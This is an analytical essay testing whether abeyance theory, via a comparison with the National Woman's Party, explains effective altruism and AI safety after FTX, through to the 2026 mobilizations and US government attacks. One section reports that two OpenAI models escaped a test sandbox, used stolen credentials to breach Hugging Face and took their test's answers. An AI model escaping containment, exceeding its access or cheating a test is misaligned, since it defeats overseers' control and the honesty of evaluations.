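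Before FTX collapsed, people with EA jobs rarely left the movement. *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* (2021) looked at people who worked for EA organizations and had attended a virtual conference in 2020, and found signs that 95.3 percent were still involved the next year. Todd had separately estimated 95.6 percent. If Todd's rate held for five years, about 80 percent would remain (0.956⁵ ≈ 0.80).

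*Retention in EA* compared the loss of 20 percent of EA's 2,000 most engaged people over five years with dropout rates in other groups. Estimates for civil rights activists who had signed up for Freedom Summer, the 1964 voter registration drive in Mississippi, ranged from 15 to 51 percent. The rate for teenagers heavily involved in Southern Baptist megachurches was 54 percent. EA's retention looked slightly better than average, though the studies defined dropping out in different ways.

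These figures are from before the FTX collapse, and nobody seems to have repeated the count since 2022. The follow-up survey after the collapse suggests that people's loyalty weakened more often than it ended, though the survey would have missed most people who had already left.

Pledges are a harder test because they cost money. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that new 10 percent pledges grew by 24 percent in 2025, which would bring them to about 1,100, a quarter below the 2022 peak. The charity also found that pledgers drop out faster than it had thought. Only about 30 percent record donations on its platform five years after they start, although some of the others may still give without recording it.

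Staying hurt the reputations of EA's staff, and CEA says the damaged brand made some candidates for communications jobs nervous. CEA wanted seven people on its communications team by the end of 2025 and had three. But most EA staff were paid, unlike NWP volunteers. Commitment was probably strong in EA's core and fairly ordinary among its wider membership, though the evidence for the core comes mostly from before the crisis.

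### Exclusiveness

The NWP's leaders twice defeated members who wanted to expand the party, whereas EA's leaders wanted their movement to grow but could not achieve this for two years.

Applications to CEA's conferences fell for two years in a row, and the organizers cut travel grants to save money. If CEA had shrunk EA by choice, applications should have held steady while it rejected more people. Some student groups also lapsed. In 2025, CEA revived several university groups, including one at Stanford, where students had founded the MATS fellowship only four years earlier. A plan to keep only a small elite would not have let the Stanford group lapse. Matt Reardon, who remembers 2022 as a year when EA's rise "seemed unstoppable", has started a separate project to rebuild its in-person communities.

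CEA did stay selective. It says it held its largest EA Global conference in 2025 without lowering the admissions bar, and it makes the same claim about its programmes in general. It also favoured groups at a few universities where it expected to find unusually able students, even though these groups added little to its totals. But EA Global was already selective before FTX collapsed, so the crisis did not produce this policy.

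Alongside its selective events, CEA tried to reach many more newcomers. Attendance at its virtual events rose from 1,230 in 2024 to 2,630 in 2025, and CEA increased the number of EA Summits from three to nine. According to CEA, the number of people who took a first step, such as reading several pages of its website, rose from about 47,000 to 58,000. It planned slower growth for 2026 while it prepared for a much larger expansion from 2027.

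EA lacks exclusiveness in Taylor's sense. Its inner circle is hard to enter, but its leaders treated the movement's shrinkage as a problem to fix.

### Centralization

EA has no leader or spokesperson, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can told the agency that this was a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told." Many effective altruists would find the claim that EA has no leader incomplete, because they have argued for years about who runs the movement.

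In *Decision making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill (2023) thought EA had the "worst of both worlds". To some outsiders it looked like a single body responsible for everything its members did, but it lacked the coordination and clear decisions of one. He leaned towards less centralization and planned to leave the board of Effective Ventures' British charity. He also wrote that nobody owned the EA brand and that anyone could claim to belong.

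By contrast, *In what sense does EA have something like a leadership?* points out that CEA owns the trademark "Effective Altruism" and has sometimes used it to pressure other projects. CEA also decides who may attend EA Global, where people find jobs and funders. MacAskill is right that nobody can expel an effective altruist from the movement, but CEA can make it considerably harder for someone to take part.

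After Effective Ventures broke up, most of its projects answered to their own boards, while CEA became more ambitious. In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, CEA said it should play a leading role in steering the community, but added that "stewardship of EA is not ownership of EA".

Recent decisions by CEA and 80,000 Hours show how little central control EA has. In August 2024 CEA recommitted itself to promoting EA's general principles instead of any one cause, and the next year 80,000 Hours chose to concentrate on artificial general intelligence. The two organizations share a funder, and CEA's chief operating officer sits on one of 80,000 Hours' boards, yet they made nearly opposite decisions about what EA's main institutions should be for. Alice Paul stopped members of the NWP from taking up other causes, but nobody in EA had the authority to stop 80,000 Hours from changing its focus.

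Money gives Coefficient Giving a different kind of power. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that she had always hoped it would serve many donors, but in 2025 roughly four fifths of the money it directed still came from her and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving also helps decide which AI safety organizations come into existence, beyond choosing among applicants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff explain that they closed an open call for proposals so they could spend more time finding people to fill gaps they had identified.

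EA's funding was centralized, but its strategy was much less so. A grantee can still ignore its funder's advice, at least until the grant runs out. Donors mostly control what a project can afford, and that control did not give EA the single plan that Taylor saw in the NWP.

### Culture

EA's shared practices survived. Its members still meet at conferences, argue on the same forum and pledge part of their income. At the 2025 EA Global conference in New York, 8 percent of attendees made a pledge. The forum's giving season that year drew a record 113 posts.

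The name "effective altruism" fared less well. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* quotes a Wired interview in which Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called the term "a bit of an outdated term" and said she did not identify with it. She is married to Karnofsky, one of the movement's best-known figures. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, was also prominent in the movement's early days and now distances himself from it.

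People in AI safety often use "EA-adjacent" for someone who shares many of EA's ideas and contacts but declines the label. The habit is common enough that a CEA employee's April Fools' post mocking it became one of the most popular in the forum's history. One job candidate told the employee that she had avoided applying for anything that would put EA on her CV. After reading the post, she changed her mind and applied to CEA.

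Why people drop the EA name matters for abeyance theory. Those who hide the identity to protect their careers may take it up again when the climate improves, but those who have come to disagree with EA, or who only ever cared about AI, probably will not. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a fear that prominent people and organizations now think EA's ideas led them to the right problem but are of no further use. Berger's position is somewhere between these. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the label had "a lot of baggage" but that EA's goal was still central to his organization's work.

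CEA sees some recovery, with higher morale and more people willing to speak up for EA. Because CEA is in charge of improving EA's brand, it would be inclined to notice good signs, but it admitted its own work had not yet made much difference to outsiders.

EA contrasts most sharply with the NWP, which kept calling itself feminist when no other group would. In EA, the members who gained the most influence over AI were often among the first to avoid the name. Shanil Wijesinghe, a nonprofit worker who attended EA Global in October 2026, told AFP that EA was "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". If he is right, EA can pass on its ideas and methods fairly easily but has much less collective identity to hand down.

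### The four-part test

The results for EA and AI safety differ on the two conditions that matter most.

| Condition | Effective altruism | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier peak | Yes, in 2022, though a small one by the standards of mass movements | No, it had fewer staff in 2022 than in 2025 |
| Hostile period with reduced activity | Yes, moderately, in 2023 and 2024 | No, with a possible exception for US federal campaigning from 2025 |
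| Persistent core | Yes, with many changes of leader | Yes, and many newcomers joined it |
| Traceable transfer to a later mobilization | Undecided for 2023 and 2024 | Transfers to new organizations, but no revival to explain |

EA meets the second condition only narrowly. After two years of decline, CEA's programmes grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025 with almost no increase in comparable spending. Some of that growth came from new events and better emails, so it does not measure a change in public feeling. Still, CEA largely reversed the decline in a year, so the decline was not very deep, and it was far shallower than the NWP's postwar losses.

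The answer also depends on who counts as part of EA. If the movement includes everyone who took up AI safety through EA and still works on it, its largest branch was growing and the movement may not have declined at all. If it includes only people who use the name, the decline is real, but part of it comes from people who kept doing the same work and stopped using the name. Taylor's account of American feminism had the same problem.

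In 2023, the independent AI safety groups that depend on grants were short of money but had a larger audience than ever before. A defender of abeyance could instead define AI safety narrowly, as only these groups, but a shortage of money does not make the period hostile.

### Three rival accounts

One rival account is that nothing was in abeyance because AI safety grew throughout. A sustained drop in the number of people doing the work would count against this, but the staff estimates show growth. Nobody counted the field every year, so a short dip in 2023 could have gone unnoticed. A dip of a few months, however, would not be enough to support a theory about surviving long periods of hostility. The account is right about AI safety as a whole, but it does not explain where the growth came from or cover EA's own troubles.

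Another explanation is that EA was in trouble and AI safety survived by leaving it for companies and governments. If so, most of the work should have moved to employers who would continue it without the movement's money, training or contacts. But the large AI companies and government institutes employed just over a fifth of the field in 2025. The count for the companies is probably too low, yet doubling it would raise the share to only about 29 percent, so most of the field was still elsewhere. Berger also told Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping their staff, which makes it uncertain that the work will last there.

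Many people who seemed to leave EA stayed close to it. Rethink Priorities announced that Wildeford would step down as co-chief executive, but he stayed on to work on AI and continued to advise a policy institute that Rethink Priorities sponsored. The boards of 80,000 Hours include a former head of METR and an executive at Longview Philanthropy. The account fits researchers whose new employers would have hired them anyway, but it poorly describes people who changed their job title and kept the same colleagues, funders and aims.

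On the last account, AI safety was a professional field with a patron, much like a branch of science that one foundation decides to build up, and was never a mass movement. The best way to tell a movement from a field like this is to see what happens when the patron stops paying. Committed members of a movement would carry on with less, as the NWP's did, while professionals would mostly find other work.

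Berger's description supports the patron account. He told Smith that organizations such as Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He also thinks philanthropy should pay for work that has a strong ethical case but would not win a majority vote or find paying customers. As the head of a foundation, Berger has an interest in saying this, but few of these research groups could have paid their staff from small donations.

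Nothing has fully tested what the field would do without its patron. When Good Ventures dropped Lightcone Infrastructure, readers of Lightcone's forum helped keep it going, as members of a movement might. The people who lost their FTX grants would be a better test, but there is little record of what happened to them. The NWP also had a rich patron, so patronage alone cannot rule out abeyance. But the NWP had a mass movement in its past, while AI safety had never held the kind of broad campaign that Taylor's theory starts from.

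The growth account and the patron account complement each other. AI safety grew because AI became important to companies, governments and the public, and Moskovitz and Tuna's money let independent groups take part in that growth. EA's core played a large part by supplying many of the founders and much of the training, but abeyance isn't needed to explain that role.

### Where the comparison with the NWP fails

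The NWP had to outlast indifference and ridicule from opponents who thought its members were cranks. EA's crisis began with a donor who, unlike the NWP's main donor, was accused of stealing billions of dollars. EA's leaders had encouraged and praised him, and many members blamed them. The commenter who criticized Beckstead's slow departure also wrote that the community had "meaningfully contributed" to an $8 billion fraud.

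The scandal changes which of Taylor's features help a movement survive. When the public is hostile but there has been no scandal, a small group that trusts its leader and ignores outside opinion may outlast an open one. After a scandal, those habits look like part of the cause. Many effective altruists lost trust in their leaders after FTX, and a tighter, more secretive EA would probably have lost more members. New trustees and independent charities were a sensible response, even though they reduced the continuity that helps movements survive in Taylor's theory.

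Outsiders can also revive attention to a scandal at a time the movement doesn't choose. In early 2026 CEA was preparing for *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX, without knowing how it would portray EA.

The movements in *5 historical case studies for an EA in decline* are closer to EA in this respect, but they differ in others. As New Atheism broke up, religion was also becoming less central to American politics, so its members lost much of their reason to organize. Effective altruists who moved to AI safety, by contrast, saw the danger they had warned about become more prominent just as their movement lost its good reputation.

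The difference in resources is just as large. By the 1950s the NWP could no longer afford to publish its journal. CEA spent $21.8 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes. A movement with that much money could get through two bad years even without any of Taylor's five features.

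## What does the theory predict about remobilization, and what happened in 2025 and 2026?

In 2023 and 2024, nobody could say whether effective altruism's core had passed anything on to a later mobilization, because none had begun. One began in 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies signed a joint letter, one researcher's resignation drew an enormous audience, and students walked out of class to demand a freeze on AI development. People and groups from or close to the old core were involved in all three. But AI incidents strongly influenced when people mobilized and how many joined, and climate organizers supplied much of the protest experience.

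### Five predictions

Taylor's theory implies that a movement's core passes on its networks, repertoire and collective identity, so campaigns after a revival should show traces of each. It also implies that the habits that keep a small group alive should cause trouble once many people join. The last prediction below owes as much to Sawyers and Meyer, who objected that movements in abeyance lose fights they could have won.

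| Prediction | Reason | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the old core help found or staff new campaigns | The core keeps activists in touch and in practice | The founders had no ties to the core |
| New campaigns reuse the core's aims and tactics | The core preserves a repertoire | The campaigners got both elsewhere |
| The core's identity becomes a symbol or a liability | The core preserves a collective identity | Neither supporters nor opponents care about it |
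| Newcomers clash with a small, centralized leadership | Leaders who kept control in hard times are slow to share it | Newcomers accept the leaders or simply bypass them |
| The core misses openings for public campaigning | Quiet work gives little practice in mass protest | The core campaigns promptly and draws a crowd |

Some of these predictions are easy to satisfy. AI safety is such a small field that almost any new campaign will include someone who knows the old core, so it matters whether that person did something others could not easily have done. The prediction about identity covers two opposite outcomes and fails only if people are indifferent. A clash over central control is less likely in EA than in the National Woman's Party (NWP), because EA had centralized funding but no single strategy.

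The theory predicts the form of a revival but not its date or size, because Taylor's five features don't determine when the political climate will improve or how many people will respond. The NWP could use its proposal in 1964 because other people had brought a civil rights bill before Congress. If an AI accident sets off a mobilization, that therefore doesn't refute abeyance theory, but the size of the mobilization isn't evidence for it either.

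### EA's recovery since January 2025

EA was growing again more than a year before the events of summer 2026. The programmes of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) grew by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, which reversed most of their earlier decline. New pledges to give a tenth of income, however, were still below their 2022 peak.

CEA held an EA Global conference in New York in mid-October 2026. CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, cited the attendance when he told AFP, "We're on an up right now." AFP described the movement as still growing but gave no attendance figure. CEA had planned for slower growth in 2026, so the evidence of an upturn that year is mostly Robinson's statement.

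The accidents happened after the growth of 2025, so they can't have caused it. They may well have prompted the interest in 2026, since Robinson said the scrutiny that began that summer had made people curious about EA. Conferences and pledges show that the core was recruiting again, but remobilization also requires public campaigning, which EA's recovery figures do not measure.

### The summer's incidents

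Public protest about AI risk was still small in early 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office of between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign demanded a pause from anyone who was not "consistently candid", a joke about Sam Altman's dismissal that few passers-by would have understood.

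In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the models used a previously unknown software flaw they had found to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and got the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. People who had warned for years that AI systems might escape human control could now cite this incident.

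| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| July 23 | Two members of Congress introduce AI bills |
| July 28 | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research publish an investigation of the breach |
| August 28 | The student campaign Irreplaceable launches |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
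| September 12 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for companies to pace AI development |
| October 3 | Online creators launch Team Human, a campaign for a global slowdown |
| October 20 | Students hold walkouts |

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing development if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

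The GitHub user akrolsmir saved the list of signers on the day of publication, when 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Andrew Trask's figures from that evening, which compare the number of signers with each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

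| Company | Share who signed | Employees | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has particularly close ties to EA, so this would fit with people from the old network being especially keen to sign. But Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders had also signed, so its employees took little risk in signing.

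The clearest evidence of help from near the old core comes from a hostile article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* says that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organizational support. According to the article, Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA Global conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

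If these details are right, they support the prediction about founders and staff, but not the article's larger claim that effective altruists manipulated employees, politicians and the public. A past job or an EA Forum account shows that someone had contact with effective altruists, but not that effective altruists controlled them. The article also describes the letter as a call to slow AI development, which many signers did not want. Peter Wildeford, formerly co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities and now head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause".

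The open letter was a familiar tactic in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute had used one in 2023 to ask for a six-month pause and another in October 2025 to call for a ban on research towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed the first letter. The 2026 organizers made a milder request, and thezvi thinks their letter drew so many signers because they asked only for preparation, wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause, and did not spell out the worst dangers.

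But technology workers had little need to learn petitioning from effective altruists. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the company's plan to collect their computer-use data for AI training. Only 62 Meta employees were on the first day's list for "Pacing the Frontier". Over 600 people laid off by Oracle had also signed a joint letter about severance pay and healthcare. The use of a petition is therefore weak evidence that the tactic was transferred from the core.

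The letter's aim is somewhat better evidence, because AI safety writers had discussed machines improving themselves long before ChatGPT. But the companies had reached the subject through their own work. In June, Anthropic published research on its models' growing role in AI development and said it would be good to have the option of slowing down. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had recently called for an international body to set standards for advanced AI, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

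The organizers were probably already working on the statement when the breach happened, and the breach probably brought them extra signatures. The statement never mentions Hugging Face, and one week would have been very little time to bring together senior scientists from rival companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability, which employees had seen for themselves. One signer at Google wrote that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of testing what AI models could do.

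### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, one of the letter's signers, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He was 27 and had spent three years at the two companies making AI more capable through work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* says he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year partly because of its reputation for safety.

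According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon's posts had 169 million views by September 13, or 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts about leaving OpenAI in 2024. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI.

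The Stanford Review treats the launch as a planned media campaign. It says the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that his account was less than a week old and had no followers. Within 15 minutes, three accounts had reposted him, including those of Encode general counsel Nathan Calvin and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes AI forecasts.

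Some planning is likely, since a newspaper interview has to be arranged, and Calvin and Kokotajlo may have known what was coming. Such help from the AI safety network would be useful, because an account with no followers needs someone to share its first post, but it does not explain 169 million views. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) names the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the journalists Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball among those who responded. They have little in common politically. The Stanford Review lists EA ties for many of the people it names, but none for Coxon.

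The comparison with Leike suggests that circumstances mattered a lot. Leike had been a leader of OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, so he was better placed than Coxon to judge the company's safety. He made a similar complaint, and the same movement could spread it, but it reached about 6 million views. Coxon's language was more frightening, and his media launch may have been better. But when Leike spoke out in 2024, the AI safety network already existed and the Hugging Face breach had not yet happened. Coxon wrote that warning shots like the breach had made agreements between companies to pace development more feasible.

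Members of the old core were ready for the audience he attracted. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Representative Greg Casar took the danger of extinction seriously after encountering the book. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon resigned, Soares planned a meeting with one representative, and about six eventually came in with questions.

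This is one of the closest parallels with the NWP in 1964. Soares had kept making an unfashionable argument, and when events gave politicians a reason to listen, he had a book and an explanation ready. The parallel is incomplete because the NWP got a word added to a law, while a crowded meeting and a few alarmed representatives are only an opportunity to influence policy and may lead to nothing.

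### Irreplaceable and the October walkouts

Irreplaceable wants the government to pause AI development and put it under public control. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that the campaign launched with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org. The campaign advertised for organizers at $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen campuses each, and planned walkouts at more than 100 colleges.

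Irreplaceable's link to AI safety is the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction. Protos says The Atlantic identified Jeremy Ornstein as a strategist for Irreplaceable who also works at the Center. Protos also says that the day before the launch, the founder of an AI safety fellowship told effective altruists that Irreplaceable had originated at the Center. Ornstein's two jobs are good evidence of a tie, but the claim about Irreplaceable's origin is weaker because it comes secondhand from someone who apparently ran neither organization.

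Irreplaceable's funding remains unverified. Its privacy page names an Education Fund and an Action Fund but discloses no donors. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to EA, reports that the Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, but that does not show that Coefficient Giving pays for the student campaign. The advertised wages are not evidence of a billionaire donor either, because many foundations or wealthy individuals could pay them. Nine organizers could cover just over 100 campuses for $18,000 a week, or about $144,000 for eight weeks.

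The walkouts took place, though their total size is unknown. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) named Irreplaceable as the national sponsor and listed seven universities and colleges whose students were expected to take part on October 20. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reported that students walked out at Northeastern University and that demonstrators gathered at the State House, where the president of the state's largest teachers' union spoke.

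Students at Florida A&M University also walked out. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause* reported that organizers expected action at more than 50 locations, fewer than the 100 colleges in the original plan. Neither figure is a count of actual walkouts, and the two are hard to compare because students from several colleges could meet at one location, as in Boston.

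The campaign's tactics came mainly from outside EA. Effective altruists had plenty of experience with research, fellowships and open letters but hardly any with school walkouts, so it made sense to hire climate organizers. According to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, the Sunrise Movement had also held its own protests that touched on AI, where data centres' energy use and job losses were among the minor themes.

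Local groups changed the aims as well. The national demand for a freeze resembles the pause that the Future of Life Institute sought in 2023. But at Florida A&M, students organized with Dream Defenders and spoke mostly about surveillance and about software that rejects job applicants. In Boston, the teachers' union wanted "schools, not screens". Someone who joined for these reasons might lose interest if the government tested AI models for catastrophic risks but let schools and employers use them freely.

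### Identity, leadership and missed openings

Opponents have made EA's name a liability for these campaigns. Protos, The Stanford Review and The Dossier all present ties to EA as a reason for suspicion. The hostility extends beyond the right and people who want faster AI development. The New Republic accuses effective altruists of deferring to a chosen elite and of justifying concentrated wealth and power. The US government's attacks that autumn made the label even more damaging.

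The prediction about identity therefore holds, but it does little to support abeyance theory, because the FTX fraud would have damaged EA's name whether or not the movement had gone into abeyance. Newcomers honouring the old core would be more distinctive evidence for the theory. There is a little of this in the geneticist Nadav Brandes's remark to AFP that nobody would take AI risk very seriously without those pioneers. But he was attending an EA conference, and the letter did not mention the movement. The NWP's leader became a symbol only after the new feminist movement had formed, so it may also be too early to look for a similar symbol.

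There is less evidence of newcomers clashing with the core's leaders. Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation, split in April 2026. According to The Dossier, the people who originally incorporated it had worked at the Center for AI Safety. The campaign appointed the Republican activist Amy Kremer as chair and chose to work only with conservatives, while its progressive staff left to form another group. If the account is accurate, the split was over party politics rather than control of the organization.

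Coxon's quarrel with Anthropic comes closer to the predicted clash, since he accused a small group of executives of gambling with everyone's lives. But he was an employee in dispute with a company, and Amodei largely agreed with him. Students at Florida A&M did not need to fight EA's leaders because they already had their own organization. The evidence so far counts against the prediction, but a clash could still come, since many letter signers oppose the immediate freeze that Irreplaceable demands. Similarly, some union women withdrew from the National Organization for Women a year after its founding, after it took up the Equal Rights Amendment.

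The core also has little control over people at the edges of a public campaign. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Taylor thought an abeyance structure helps prevent destructive escalation by keeping activists occupied, but a chat server that anyone can join can do very little of that.

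The prediction of missed openings fits the months before the breach better than the months after it. The March rally suggests that the movement had not learned to reach ordinary people, even though many of them already disliked AI companies. The movement acted quickly after July. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Irreplaceable launched about a month later. On October 3 Team Human began its campaign with help from the Center for AI Safety, which said the participating creators had more than 300 million combined subscribers. That figure counts people who follow several creators more than once, and it doesn't show how many subscribers supported a slowdown.

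The Center also ran a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes and helped host a retreat for actors, creators and media executives. These efforts may achieve little, but a group that preferred quiet lobbying would be unlikely to make them. The Center had been campaigning in public since 2023, so this part of the core had never gone into abeyance.

### Would the incidents have been enough?

The simplest alternative explanation is that frightening AI systems caused the mobilization and would have done so without EA. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced their bills within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, and Lieu cited the breach directly. The Stanford Review points out that both men had received donations from Anthropic, but this doesn't show that Anthropic or effective altruists wrote the bills, and a congressman could notice a major computer break-in without a social movement's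 help.

Public concern also rose with events. Data from the pollster David Shor, relayed by thezvi, suggest that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one September week as it had over the previous year. In the same data, 64 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Coxon's resignation had made people more worried, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, and most voters probably still cared more about grocery prices or the health system.

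Students have protested about AI without any visible help from the old core. On the day of the national walkouts, a few dozen students at San Diego State University marched against their university system's contract with OpenAI. KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026) mentions a student group concerned with education but does not mention Irreplaceable, though the shared date may not be a coincidence. The contract first cost $17 million, and the university system renewed it for three years at $39 million after campuses had cut jobs.

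A November walkout in New Haven, Connecticut, is a cleaner case. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) reports that nearly 200 students left an arts high school after it made an AI-generated poster of one of them. That student organized the protest with another student. They talked about art, water and their future careers, and the article mentions neither the Hugging Face breach nor an outside campaign. Turnout was about equal to the higher estimate for the March rally outside Anthropic, whose organizers could draw on an established movement.

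These cases suggest that many young people would have protested about AI in 2026 even if EA had never existed. But they would probably have had different demands. Students angry about a poster or a software contract had no obvious reason to ask for an international agreement on automated AI research.

The old core also helped people understand what the breach meant. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation on August 26. According to The Stanford Review, its authors included Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Coefficient Giving, and Hjalmar Wijk, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute. These careers are better evidence of a transfer of expertise than of the conspiracy the Review alleges, because donors close to EA had paid for years to train people who could examine such an incident independently of OpenAI. A security company might have explained how the models got in, but fewer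 people outside the AI companies were prepared to investigate why the models had tried to do so.

Employees might have organized a letter without the nonprofits, since they had their own fears and the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. Outside help may have mattered most in getting rivals to agree on one text. Coxon could have resigned without Encode, and the breach would still have made his warning more believable, but fewer people might have seen it. Irreplaceable is harder to imagine without its paid organizers. How much of the October protest should count as inherited from EA depends heavily on who paid those organizers, which is still unknown.

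## What could the US government's hostility in late 2026 do to the movement?

Senior US officials spent much of September 2026 attacking effective altruism by name. By early December, no investigation, tax measure or funding restriction aimed at an EA organization had become public. The government had, however, acted against Anthropic, and Trump's allies wanted to keep EA-linked nonprofits out of AI auditing. So far the attacks threaten EA's reputation more than its funding, and their most likely effect is to push AI safety further away from EA.

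### What officials said

David Sacks, then Trump's AI and cryptocurrency czar, made one of the main charges almost a year before the others joined in. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires and the groups they fund.

The attacks spread after September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei called for companies to pace AI development. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X by September 15. The account that posted it was named for the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired EA's founders, writes in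 *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that the slogan ran across a picture of Trump saluting and that he at first took it for satire.

Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he predicted that people would soon find out who the doomsayers were working for, and hinted that it was someone who did not wish America well.

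*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on September 24 an effort by Trump's supporters to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), citing Axios, says that a memo circulating in the White House that week called EA's ideology globalist and cult-like. According to AFP, the memo also accused EA of preferring to save "shrimp over families". Such a memo is weaker evidence of government policy than a signed order or a post from an official account.

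*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military. He was probably talking about Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for some purposes.

### What the government did

| Date | Event | Kind | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
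| November 2025 | Sacks attacks the "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Words | EA donors and AI safety groups |
| Early 2026 | Hegseth threatens to end a $200 million contract | Threat | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Commerce Department imposes export controls | Action | Anthropic |
| By September 15, 2026 | Defense Department posts its slogan | Words | EA |
| Late September 2026 | Memo circulates in the White House | Words | EA |
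| Early October 2026 | Trump appoints Sacks and Michael to his AI task force | Appointment | No organization directly |

The government's harshest measures hit Anthropic, a company with EA ties, rather than EA itself. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Hegseth told the company to drop these limits or lose its contract and be designated a supply chain risk, according to Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, which sides with the government. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that the dispute led to the takedown of the company's Fable and Mythos models.

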